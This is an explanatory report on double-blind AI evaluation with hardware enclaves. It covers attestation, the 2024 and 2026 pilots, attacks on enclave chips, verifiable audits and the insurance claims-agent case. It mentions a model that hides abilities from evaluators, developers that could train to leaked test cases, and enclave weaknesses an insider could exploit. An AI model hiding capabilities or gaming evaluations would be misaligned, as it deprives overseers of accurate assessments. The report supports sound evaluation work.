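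The chip encrypts the enclave's working memory with a separate key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The program inside works with unencrypted data, but an administrator who copies the memory from outside gets unreadable data. Software in the enclave encrypts anything it writes to disk. Large language models run mainly on graphics chips (GPUs), which need the same protection, and Nvidia's H100 was the first GPU to offer it.

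This protection does not ensure that the program inside the enclave is trustworthy. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one manufacturer's enclaves, explains that the technology protects the environment in which a program runs, not the program itself. The enclave will not stop a program from emailing the evaluator's cases to the developer, though it will keep the cloud provider from reading them as they leave.

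### Checking the software before sending anything

Each side therefore needs to know exactly which software the enclave is running. Both can check this using digital fingerprints, short codes that change completely if a single character of a file changes. When the enclave starts, each layer of software takes the fingerprint of the next layer before starting it, from the firmware through the operating system to the application. The chip then signs the list of fingerprints, and this signed list is the core of the attestation report.

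A fingerprint shows whether software has changed, but not what it does. To link the fingerprint to what the software does, programmers publish their source code and ensure that everyone who builds it gets an identical file, which is known as a reproducible build. The evaluator can then read the code, build it and compare fingerprints, or rely on somebody else who has. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest person who gets a different fingerprint can expose a swap by publishing it.

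Before releasing any data, each side makes three checks:

- The signature on the report traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
- The report contains a random number that the side has just chosen, so nobody can have saved the report from an earlier session.
- Every fingerprint matches the software that the side has agreed to trust.

The report also includes a public key that the enclave created when it started. Each side uses that key to set up its encrypted connection, so it knows it is connected to the enclave in the report and not to another machine with a copy of the report.

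The software has to differ from what companies normally run, because an ordinary server lets an administrator log in remotely and change the program after the chip has signed the report. An operating system for enclaves therefore has no remote login, keyboard or screen. The lowest layer is the chip's own firmware, which manufacturers keep secret, so nobody outside can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because every customer gets the same firmware, which makes it hard to target one of them, and because each side can reject a chip with outdated firmware.

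Engineers can make subtle mistakes when building these systems. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, built a system of enclaves that summarises users' private messages without letting Meta read them, and hired outside reviewers before launching it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them severe. (TEE stands for "trusted execution environment", the technical name for an enclave.) In one case, the system loaded a settings file after taking the fingerprints. An insider could have used that file to add malicious code, and the enclave's report would have shown nothing wrong. In another, the reports contained no fresh random number, so an attacker who broke into one enclave once could have impersonated it indefinitely.

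Meta fixed both before launch. But an evaluator with ten employees shouldn't expect to build its own system without making the kind of mistakes that one of the world's largest software companies made. It would do better to use software that specialists have already reviewed, and to ask what the fingerprints don't cover.

### Protecting two users from each other

An attestation report protects one customer from the cloud provider. In a double-blind evaluation, two customers share the enclave, and the evaluator worries mainly about the developer rather than the cloud provider. *INTCC* (2026), a proposal for enclaves with several users, explains that the report certifies the software as it was at the start but can't cover the instructions another user gives it later.

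For simple calculations, the parties can agree on the whole program beforehand. Trask and colleagues use a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Each millionaire reads the program, checks the report and sends a balance. Neither has to trust the other, because the program can do nothing with the balances except compare them.

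An evaluation is harder because the programs themselves contain secrets. The code that runs a model reveals how the developer designed it. The code that scores the replies may reveal what the evaluator is looking for, and a developer could then train a model to score well. Each side therefore wants to keep its code private, but shouldn't accept the other's code without being able to read it.

Trask and colleagues get around this by breaking the code into pieces too small to be secret. A leading model's design may be valuable, but it consists of operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers, which textbooks explain and which can't send data anywhere. Each side may therefore black out the sensitive parts of its code. A tool called syft-restrict then confirms that the blacked-out parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can open a network connection or write to a place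 from which data could leave. This tells the evaluator what kinds of operations the hidden code uses without revealing how the developer arranged them.

The result can still leak information about the model. For example, an evaluator's hidden scoring code could conceal a piece of the model in the last digits of a score. A single score can leak very little, because an eight-digit number holds about 27 bits of information, while a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights holds 128 billion bits. Thousands of long files could hide more, so the two sides should agree on the form and size of the result before they start.

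### The seven steps

The software that coordinates the process is PySyft, an open-source program from the nonprofit OpenMined. Trask and colleagues set out seven steps.

1. The developer gathers its model's weights and the code that runs it, the evaluator gathers its test cases and scoring code, and they agree to work together.
2. One of them starts an enclave, usually at a cloud provider, and pays for it. In return it gets one privilege, the ability to switch the enclave off.
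3. Both ask the enclave for an attestation report and check it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each uploads a fake version of its secret for the other to practise on. The evaluator might get a dummy model that accepts questions and returns nonsense. They can skip this step if both use a standard format.
5. Both upload their real secrets and their code, with any parts blacked out.
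6. Each reads the other's code, along with the confirmation that the blacked-out parts stay within the agreed list, and approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to one side or both, as they chose when they submitted the code.

The secrets enter the enclave at step 5, before either side has approved the other's code at step 6. Between these steps, only PySyft's block on unapproved code protects the secrets. This is why the check at step 3 is so important, and why it matters that outsiders can read PySyft's source code.

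The procedure also lets the developer choose the model. An evaluator that follows all seven steps knows that its cases went to the model in the enclave, but not whether customers use that model.

### The Gemini pilots of 2026

The Google DeepMind pilots, which Isaac and colleagues announced on 27 August 2026, used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the lightest model in a family Google released in 2025. The model ran in Google's own cloud on a single Nvidia H100, alongside an Intel processor with encrypted memory.

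The first evaluator was AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit whose staff include Miles Brundage of *Frontier AI Auditing*. It used prompts that no model had ever processed, from a reserve kept for AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. AVERI tested whether the model would help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and violent crime, produce hate speech, or encourage self-harm. It held the keys to the prompts and replies, and its staff judged the replies themselves. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own secret prompts, about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined, Google could see neither the prompts nor the replies in either test.

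The pilots are evidence that two organisations with real secrets can agree on such a test and complete it, which nobody had shown before with a developer's private model. But Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilots provide no evidence about how safe Gemini is. A reader can't tell whether it refused every dangerous request or half of them.

The account also comes entirely from the participants, who work for Google, OpenMined and the organisations that did the testing. The first author, Andrew Trask, works for both Google and OpenMined, and Google was an early funder of PySyft. Such ties are normal for a first demonstration, but a bank that wanted to rely on a double-blind result would have reason to ask for an outside review like the one Meta commissioned.

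### The 2024 trial

The pilots grew out of a smaller trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, explains that the trial used public material in place of real secrets. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a publicly available model, instead of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset.

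They wanted to know how much work it takes for two organisations to approve a calculation together. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total. People spent the rest creating and approving the calculation. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) says that the evaluation ran in under two hours, so the two figures may measure different things. It adds that Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code. The evaluators could also see the model's whole design, which did no harm with GPT-2 but would be unacceptable to most developers.

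| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, already public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with private weights |
| Tests | Five rows of a public dataset | Unused AILuminate prompts; the Singapore institute's own prompts |
| Code | Visible to both sides | Partly hidden, and some of it impossible to check |
| Cloud provider | Microsoft, which was neither developer nor evaluator | Google, which was also the developer |
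| Who verified the attestation report | Services run by Microsoft and Nvidia | Services run by Google |

The 2026 pilots were a much harder test of whether organisations would entrust real secrets to an enclave. But the other trial, which had no real secrets to protect, had the better arrangement in the last two rows of the table.

### What the evaluators took on trust

Trask and colleagues admit to several gaps between their design and what they ran, the most important of which concerns Google's code. The check on blacked-out code works only if the code is made of functions that outsiders can inspect, and Gemini relies on some private functions that Google wrote. Replacing them would have taken too much engineering for the pilot, so AVERI couldn't rule out that some of Google's code could send AVERI's prompts elsewhere. Google told AVERI about this, and AVERI accepted it. Google's program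 communicated with the others through a channel that works only within one machine. This gives some protection, but the program might still open another channel.

The operating system was also not fully reproducible. Google publishes its source code and the expected fingerprints, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it. But each build includes a private signing key, so nobody outside Google can produce an identical file. AVERI could read the source code but had to trust that the file in the enclave came from it.

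Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. This weakens the method's underlying assumption that the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer won't collude. That assumption is reasonable when the cloud provider is not a party to the evaluation, but in the pilots Google owned the computer and was also the company AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from.

AVERI relied on Google to verify the report, so it had to trust Google to be honest. Google could in principle have vouched for an enclave that wasn't genuine, without colluding with anyone. If AVERI had checked Intel's signature directly, Google would have needed Intel's help, or a flaw in Intel's chip, to cheat. Google's weights, by contrast, never left computers that Google controlled.

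There is no sign that Google cheated, and it had little reason to. Cheating would have risked the reputation of its very large cloud business to see some prompts written to test one of its smallest models. The pilots also protected the prompts far better than ordinary access over the internet does, because someone would have had to steal them deliberately. The arrangement therefore protected the prompts well against accidental exposure, but less well against a determined developer.

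Isaac and colleagues say the technology can "cryptographically verify" the privacy of both sides. That claim is too strong for the pilots as they ran. To get closer to that standard, an evaluator could insist on a cloud provider that is neither developer nor evaluator, as in 2024, or could itself check the manufacturer's signature. Getting a developer to accept an outside cloud provider may be difficult, because developers like to keep their weights on their own computers. Letting the evaluator check the signature should take a developer very little effort.

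The paperwork was harder to deal with than the technical gaps. According to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review are now the main bottleneck, as the 28-minute call had suggested two years earlier. They don't report how long the legal work took. They hope that checking an enclave will eventually be as simple as looking for the padlock beside a secure address in a web browser.

### Attacks on the chips

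Everything above assumes that the enclave's contents stay secret. In 2025, several groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine can extract them. The best known of these attacks, TEE.fail, works on both Intel's and AMD's enclaves. It uses inexpensive equipment, including a small device that observes the traffic between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers could also obtain the keys used to sign attestation reports, which let an attacker bypass the protection on Nvidia's GPUs. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue a fix.

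Manufacturers regard such attacks as outside what enclaves are supposed to prevent, and *AMD SEV-SNP* says the new results "confirm rather than refute" that position. The position is a fair description of the product, but it is hard to reconcile with the assurance by Trask and colleagues that a cloud provider couldn't read the data even if it physically inspected the memory. The conflict matters because the provider is the one party that can always get physical access to the machine.

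*TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that enclaves are safer in well-guarded data centres, because these attacks require physical access. Guarding the data centre works well against outside intruders, but in the Gemini pilots Google did the guarding, so AVERI had no such protection against Google.

An attacker who steals a signing key from a chip elsewhere could use it to make an unprotected computer look like a genuine enclave, even if the real enclave is in a guarded building. Each side should therefore check that the attestation report comes from a real chip and that this chip is in the right data centre. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's system needed extra controls over which processors to trust, and Meta now publishes the identities of its approved machines.

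Occasionally an attacker needs no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the most basic secret from an older AMD server chip using software alone. The Gemini pilots used an Intel processor, so that attack wouldn't have worked on them. But an evaluator should ask which chip it will use and look up that chip's known weaknesses shortly before the test, because this information goes out of date within months.

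How much the risk of tampering matters depends on what the server holds. Few people would tamper with a server to read 300 invented insurance claims. The weights of a leading model are a far more attractive target, and prompts that test for knowledge of biological weapons could do harm if they leaked.

### Speed and size

Trask and colleagues write that their system runs with less than 5% overhead. They didn't measure this in the pilots. The figure comes from a 2023 article about H100 chips by Nvidia, which sells them.

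Other measurements suggest that this estimate is about right, though not for every set-up. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) found that an enclave on an H100 added just under 1% to the response time of a 32-billion-parameter model when the inputs were long. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report 6.7% for one large model and 11.1% in another test. They write for Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate the delay. They explain that the GPU computes at nearly full speed in an enclave, and that the delay comes from encrypting the messages between the GPU and the main processor, so it grows with the number of messages. Even at 11%, a test that normally takes ten hours would take a little over eleven, a very small delay compared with weeks of negotiation.

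Model size is a bigger obstacle. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so storing it requires at least 13 of these chips. The largest models are bigger still. Trask and colleagues say their next step is enclaves that span many machines. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues had warned in 2024 that such clusters create new risks, because the timing of messages between chips might reveal something about the model's design.

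McCann-Sayles and Verma describe a partial test of double-blind evaluation. It ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Anyone can download GLM-5.1, though, so the test didn't require a developer to risk revealing a secret.

### Results that users can check

After a double-blind test, the public has to take the participants' word for the result, and customers can't tell whether the model they're using is the one that passed. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses enclaves to solve both problems in a three-stage design.

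In the first step, which is optional, the developer makes a smaller, compressed version of its model inside an enclave. The chip signs a statement that this version came from the original. In the second step, an enclave runs the auditor's secret tests on the model and produces a single overall result. The chip signs a statement that links the result to the fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data, and the enclave publishes it in a public log. In the third step, customers use the model through another enclave, which looks up the published result and does not start if the model's fingerprint doesn't match. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking the customer's question, the answer, the model and its audit result.

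A customer of the insurance company could use such a statement to prove which model had refused a claim. Schnabl and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that has to show a court, after an accident, that the model driving the car had been audited. The design would also catch honest mistakes, such as an engineer installing last month's version. A developer would find it harder to hide a bad result because the enclave publishes the result itself. However, the design doesn't deal with someone cutting the enclave's connection before it can publish.

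Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The prototype ran in an Amazon enclave that couldn't use a GPU, so it produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave, and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that is the ratio for the processors without an enclave.) Most of the difference comes from the lack of a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with one to cost far less.

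A more lasting question is whether the compressed model behaves like the full one. It answered 51.4% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU, though some of that gap may come from other differences in the set-up. The chip's signature proves only that one model is a compressed copy of the other, not that the two behave alike. If the auditor tests the compressed model and customers get the full one, the audit result is an approximation, and nobody has measured how good it is for that model.

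Customers also have to trust the maker of the enclave, which in the prototype was Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' enclaves, so that each customer can rely on the maker it trusts most. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because breaking any one of the enclaves is enough to reveal the secrets. A developer would probably want to use as few enclaves as its customers would accept, while a sceptical customer would want as many as possible.

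The partners in the Gemini pilots protected a real model and real tests, but gave the public no way to check the work. *Attestable Audits* offers the public a great deal to verify, though its prototype used a public model and public benchmarks. A developer could combine the two approaches, but it would also have to serve its customers from enclaves, which is a much larger commitment than briefly lending a model to an evaluator.

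### Looking inside a model without seeing its weights

All these tests judge a model by its replies, so they can miss an ability that the model hides, or dangerous knowledge that remains after its developer tried to remove it. Evaluators can look for both in the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next as it processes a text. Tlaie and Farrell argued in 2025 for giving outsiders this kind of access, but developers fear that it would expose their trade secrets.

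An evaluator that could take away raw activations from every layer might be able to reconstruct much of the model without opening the file of weights. Suppose that a layer multiplies a list of 4,096 numbers by a table of weights. Someone who records the exact numbers going in and coming out gets one set of equations for each token of text. After 4,096 tokens that differ enough from one another, or about 3,000 words, there are as many equations as unknowns, and that person can solve for every weight in the table.

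*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, proposes keeping the activations inside the enclave. The evaluator would use a standard set of tools that report useful signals without revealing the weights, and a checkpoint would limit how much information leaves the enclave. For example, the evaluator might learn only whether a certain internal pattern appeared in each of 300 cases, and 300 yes-or-no answers contain far too little information to reconstruct the weights. The paper also describes three ways to divide control of the system between the parties, which was the weakest point of the Gemini pilots. According to the paper, the underlying enclaves are ready for use, but somebody still has to build and test the evaluators' tools.

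Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tried out a very similar design. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclave, report that this was the purpose of the GLM-5.1 test. Pour Demain used an existing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that copies a model's activations as each layer runs. With the tool attached, the enclave made GLM-5.1 about a third slower, compared with 6.7% in normal use. Little of this slowdown came from the tool itself. To record each layer, it makes the main processor send the GPU its instructions one at a time instead of replaying a stored sequence, and each of those messages takes extra time in an enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma think recording only the layers the evaluator needs could recover some of the lost speed.

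## What confidential evaluation offers a deploying company

In the Gemini pilots, a developer supplied a model and two evaluators the tests. No company took part as a deployer, so nobody examined a deployed system. Isaac and colleagues name "enterprises" among those who need to trust test results, but an insurance company, for example, could not learn anything about its own claims agent from reading about these pilots.

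Adding a deployer makes confidential evaluation harder. The pilots sent prompts to a model and collected its replies, whereas the claims agent reads a message, looks up a customer, checks a receipt and pays, and each step depends on the one before. The deployer also has secrets of its own, such as fraud rules and customer records. If every party has to review what every other party puts into the enclave, two parties need two reviews, three need six, and four (counting the supplier) need twelve.

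A deployer could use confidential evaluation in three ways. It could rely on a double-blind result for the model alone, commission secret tests of its own system, or let outsiders run tests on data it can't release.

### Relying on a result for the bare model

Suppose the developer of the claims agent's model took a double-blind test of resistance to prompt injection and published the score. The insurance company would learn how the model handles attacks that its developer couldn't have trained it on, which would help the company choose between suppliers. The company would learn nothing about its own database permissions or refusals. Only the developer and the evaluator would have to cooperate.

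The first time an evaluator uses a test, an ordinary contract would work almost as well as an enclave, because leaks can only inflate later scores. The enclave therefore helps most when a deployer wants to compare several models evaluated on the same test over two or three years.

Isaac and colleagues themselves write that contracts and promises not to keep data "have long kept external test prompts confidential". Trask and colleagues, writing about the same pilots, reply that such promises require trust and can fail by accident. They cite a study that found strong signs of leaked tests in about half of 31 models. But the tests in that study were well-known and public, so it doesn't show how often contracts fail.

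### Secret tests of the company's own system

The insurance company would learn much more from a secret test of the whole claims agent, because it would show how often version 3.2 fails on cases that neither the supplier nor the developer has seen. But the developer would have to lend the model's weights, and the supplier would have to provide its instructions and code.

Here too, an enclave is worth the trouble only if the evaluator will reuse the cases, or if someone has a strong reason to cheat, for example because banks will drop any insurer whose agent fails.

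A contract can't prevent data theft. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) describes months of theft at companies that run AI models for others. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that OpenRouter removed 125 services from its zero-retention list, some only as a precaution. Thieves looking for passwords have little use for the invented suitcase claims in a test, so theft is a greater danger to real customer data than to tests.

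A contract also can't prove that an honest developer learned nothing. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model solve part of a famous problem about fluid flow. If the claims agent's score jumped next year, an evaluator whose cases had passed through the developer's servers might likewise be unable to rule out that those cases had helped.

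### Testing on data that the company can't release

Real claims contain blurred receipts, missing dates and angry messages that invented claims rarely include. Testing an AI system on real claims shows how it handles a company's actual work. The deployer has to provide the data, and the model's owner has to let the model run wherever the data is.

A contract is usually enough protection when the agent is already in service. The developer's model processes the company's claims every day, so a test on old claims reveals little new to the developer. Only the evaluator gains new access to the files, and it can read them at the company's office.

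An enclave is more useful before a purchase. The insurance company may want to test another supplier's model on real claims without sharing its records, while the supplier doesn't want to hand over its model. Hospitals that consider buying medical AI often have this problem.

### MedPerf

MedPerf, a platform for medical AI, is the nearest working example of testing on data that outsiders can't see. It is run by MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate. A hospital runs the model on its own computers and shares only the scores, instead of sending its scans to the model's owner as it normally would.

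Researchers used MedPerf in a competition between AI models that outline brain tumours on scans. The organisers' paper, *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms*, says such contests usually rely on small, carefully chosen test sets from a few hospitals, which don't reflect the variety of real patients. This competition compared 41 models at 32 sites on six continents, according to Dana-Farber's *Bridging the gap between medical AI research and real world clinical impact*. MLCommons reports that a second study had 51 participating institutions by August 2024.

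Testing at many sites can reveal large differences in a model's accuracy. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the example of a model that was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another. A hospital that read only the first result would expect errors in 1 of 20 cases and might get them in more than 1 of 3.

In the original arrangement, each hospital receives a working copy of the model, which a commercial developer might refuse to provide. In August 2026 MLCommons and Google therefore announced a version that runs in a cloud enclave, on the same kind of machine as the Gemini pilots. Mitchell reports that neither the hospitals nor Google can see the patient data or the model's code during a test. The drawback is that the scans, though encrypted, now have to leave the hospital's own computers. A hospital that joined because its data stayed on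 site may need to consult its lawyers again.

*Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (Soin, Bhatu and colleagues) investigates secure multi-party computation for the same purpose, so that a hospital could try a vendor's model before using it. This method does not require trusting a chip maker, but it is far slower than an enclave for language models.

MedPerf shows that outsiders can measure models on private data at dozens of sites. A claims agent is harder to measure than a tumour model, which takes in a scan and returns an outline that software can compare with an expert's. The tumour model doesn't use tools, hold conversations or follow instructions from another company.

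### A three-party design for the claims agent

The design below is a proposal, so the insurance company could not buy it as a service. It combines the approach of the Gemini pilots, which had an evaluator but no customer data, with that of Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). That paper describes how to protect a customer's data from the model's developer and the model from the customer, but it does not include an evaluator. In the proposed design, the supplier uploads its own instructions in encrypted form as part of the insurance company's share.

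| Party | Puts into the enclave | May see | Can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's weights | The shared program and the final counts | The tests, the replies, the customer records and the fraud rules |
| Insurance company, with its supplier | The agent's instructions, policy wording, fraud rules, permissions and closed claims | The shared program, the final counts and descriptions of failures | The weights and the unused test cases |
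| Evaluator | Its test cases and scoring rules | The shared program, the final counts and replies about invented customers | The weights and the real claims |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program in the enclave contain no secrets, so that anyone can read it. The secrets are loaded later as encrypted data. This would suit the claims agent well, because its instructions and fraud rules are text and its permissions are settings. A public program for running agents could load all of these as encrypted data, so less code would be hidden from reviewers.

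The evaluator would use invented customers to test whether the agent discloses confidential information, so it could read the agent's replies without learning anything about real people. It should still promise to keep confidential any fraud rule that a reply reveals. If 4 of its 1,200 attempts succeed, it can describe those four to the insurance company so that the supplier can fix the flaws they exposed, and keep the other 1,196 secret for reuse next year.

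Testing refusals requires real claims, which nobody outside the insurance company should read. The company might choose easy claims, so it first gives the evaluator a digital fingerprint of its numbered list of small claims from the last quarter. The evaluator then picks 2,300 claim numbers at random. Two claims handlers judge each of those files without seeing the original decision, and the enclave compares their answers with the agent's.

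An enclave does not reduce the handlers' work. At ten minutes a file, 4,600 readings take about 770 hours, or nearly five months for one person. The handlers could also cheat by marking difficult claims as invalid, so the evaluator should still read perhaps 50 of the files at the company's office.

At the end, the enclave would sign and release something like this:

> The model has fingerprint A, the agent's instructions and settings have fingerprint B, and the test cases have fingerprint C. Of 1,200 attempts to obtain another customer's data, 4 succeeded. The agent refused 3 of 2,000 valid small claims and referred 160 to staff. Eleven runs stopped early.

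These counts are too short to contain the model's weights or the customers' records, but they are also too short to show why the agent refused three valid claims. The evaluator can't read the claim files, so the company's own staff would have to investigate.

### Tools, size, bargaining power and money

An agent needs outside connections, which an enclave restricts. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the enclave can communicate only through one predefined tunnel. Stand-ins inside the enclave can replace the customer database and the payment system, as in any safe test copy. But if the agent asked an airline data service whether a flight was late, the service's operator would learn part of a secret test case. The evaluator could load a table of flights beforehand, but the agent would get stuck if it asked about a flight that wasn't in the table.

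The model may also be too large for one chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper does not cover the links between chips. But the GLM-5.1 test that McCann-Sayles and Verma describe ran on eight GPUs, so size is mainly a problem for models that need several machines. A supplier that handles routine claims with a small, cheap model may need only one chip.

Bargaining power is a harder problem. If the agent handles 40,000 claims a month and uses 20 cents' worth of the model on each, the insurance company's business is worth $8,000 a month to the developer. No large developer will lend out its weights for that amount. Bigger customers can threaten to leave. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after a change in its data retention policy. The insurance company's best alternative is a supplier that uses an open-weight model,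 because the developer's cooperation is then unnecessary.

Somebody also has to pay for the reviews. If each of the twelve took a specialist one week and cost $10,000, the parties would spend $120,000 before running any tests, whereas an ordinary test of the agent might cost $150,000 in total.

### One test for a whole industry

Insurers could share these costs. Suppose that writing the cases, drafting the contracts and reviewing the program costs $600,000, and that testing each company's agent costs another $40,000. An insurer acting alone would pay $640,000 to test one agent, but if 30 insurers used the same test, each would pay $60,000.

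There is also more reason to use an enclave when the test is shared. The insurers' trade association would use the same cases on dozens of agents over several years, so a leak would do far more damage than it would after a single test. The association would also know about every attempt, so a supplier couldn't hide the ones that went badly.

Thirty insurers of this size would still bring the developer only $240,000 a month, but they might make up most of a small supplier's customers. The supplier could then choose a developer that is willing to take part.

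The tumour studies show that many institutions can organise a common test. *MedPerf* (2021), the platform's founding paper, had authors from hospitals, universities and companies such as Nvidia and Google. Insurers compete more directly than research hospitals do, and they may break competition law if they exchange their rules for paying claims. An enclave could help because no insurer would see another's rules.

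A shared test would work better for disclosure than for refusals. Giving a stranger a customer's address is wrong at every insurer, but one policy may cover a suitcase left with a hotel porter while another doesn't, so each insurer would have to supply its own correct answers for refusals. Each should also get its own result, because an industry average could hide differences as large as the one between MedPerf's hospitals. Each should also keep some money for its own tests, because if every insurer relies on the same cases, they will all miss the same attacks.

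### Matching the tested model to the one in use

A result from an enclave covers only the copy of the model tested there, and the live claims agent may be using a different model. One way to address this is attested serving, in which the developer also runs the model in an enclave when serving customers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe roughly the following process.

1. The developer encrypts the model's weights and gives the decryption key to a keyserver, a computer that stores keys and decides who may have them.
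2. An enclave starts and sends the keyserver its attestation report.
3. The keyserver releases the key only if the fingerprints in the report match software on its approved list.
4. The customer's software checks the report as well, then encrypts each question so that only the enclave can read it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic designed this for secrecy, and it can't yet confirm that the running model is the one the evaluator tested. They want the program in the enclave to be a general loader that can run many models, so its fingerprint would stay the same if the developer swapped the model. The loader would also have to put a fingerprint of the model's weights in the signed report, as in *Attestable Audits* by Schnabl and colleagues. The insurance company could then compare that fingerprint with the one in the evaluator's report.

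An agent's behaviour can change even if the model's weights stay the same. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* explains that a separate server handles most of the logic of a request before the model sees it, so a change there, such as a stricter filter, could affect the agent. The supplier's instructions also sit outside the developer's enclave, so the supplier would need its own enclave or would have to promise that the instructions hadn't changed.

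Much also depends on who approves the software. In the system Anthropic describes, its own engineers review the programs and its own server signs them. Anthropic is exploring keyservers that other organisations would run. If the insurers' evaluator ran one, it could release the key only for the version it had tested. The developer then couldn't switch models without the evaluator's permission, but the evaluator could also shut down the service, which few developers would accept.

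### What companies can buy today

When Anthropic published its design, it said the work was at an early stage and that it was "too soon to forecast" which features might follow. In December 2025, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gave about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such services by mid-2027.

Cohere, a smaller developer, has offered attested serving of its own models to business customers since September 2026. Kerner reports that it costs no more than Cohere's standard private service and that Cohere says every reply comes with an attestation report. But he found it unclear whether the system checks the enclave for each request or only once, at startup. Cohere plans to publish the software so that auditors can inspect it. An insurer whose agent runs on a Cohere model should ask whether the attestation report identifies the exact weights.

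Companies that use open-weight models have more choice. Tinfoil serves open-weight models and customers' own models from enclaves, but not closed models such as Claude. Its work with Red Hat on protecting closed models that run on other companies' computers is still research, according to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*.

A company or trade association can also rent the parts and build its own system. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced that Google's customers can have Intel check an enclave's attestation report instead of Google. That would remove one weakness of the Gemini pilots. Google also offers free software that keeps prompts encrypted until they reach the enclave.

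Buyers should test these services before relying on them. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public set of automated checks from May 2026, found that one provider supplied no attestation for a model whose name suggested end-to-end encryption. It also warns that a service can pass all the checks without being private from end to end. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system of this kind, describes the privacy of Google's consumer service as difficult to verify.

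Common formats could make the evidence easier to compare. OPAQUE (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, announced a format in August for recording what an AI system did while it ran. In September it proposed another, which would let a model's weights run only on approved hardware. But Pogorelec (2026) reports that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

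If the insurance company's agent runs on a closed model that no one serves in this way, the company can't prove that the live model is the one its evaluator tested. But it can specify the exact model version in its contract with the supplier, require notice before any change, and repeat part of the test on the live agent.

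## Keeping findings valid when the system changes

The evaluator tested version 3.2 of the claims agent in February 2027, and the insurance company wants to rely on the report until the end of August. Fathom warns that a system that passed an evaluation last month may behave differently today. In six months the agent's model, instructions, data, tools and users may all change, and the company will hear about only some of the changes.

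### What can change, and who can see it

The company knows about the changes it makes itself, such as those to policy wording, fraud rules and database permissions, but may not realise that they could affect the evaluation's findings. For example, an engineer might let the agent read old correspondence so that it can answer questions about past claims, without ever having heard of the evaluator's report.

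The supplier controls the agent's instructions, code and most of its tools, and the company learns of changes to them only if the supplier tells it. Who uses the agent, and how, can also change without anyone deciding that it should. A new partner bank may bring older customers whose children write on their behalf, or a fraudster may post a working trick on a forum. Nobody will notify the company of either change, but it can find traces of both in its logs.

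Changes at the developer are the hardest to see. A new model normally has a new name, but the same model run with new settings does not. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) notes that honest hosts choose how random the replies are, how strongly to discourage repetition and which default instructions to add, usually without documenting these choices. A host may also store the model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which can make the answers slightly worse.

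Some changes to a system are accidental. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded its Claude models' replies, and nobody detected the faults for weeks, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). At the worst point, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### How long a model version lasts

The supplier should request the model by a name that refers to one fixed version, because providers reassign some names to different models. Google reassigned "gemini-flash-latest" in January 2026 and again in May, so an agent that used this name changed models twice without any change to its own code.

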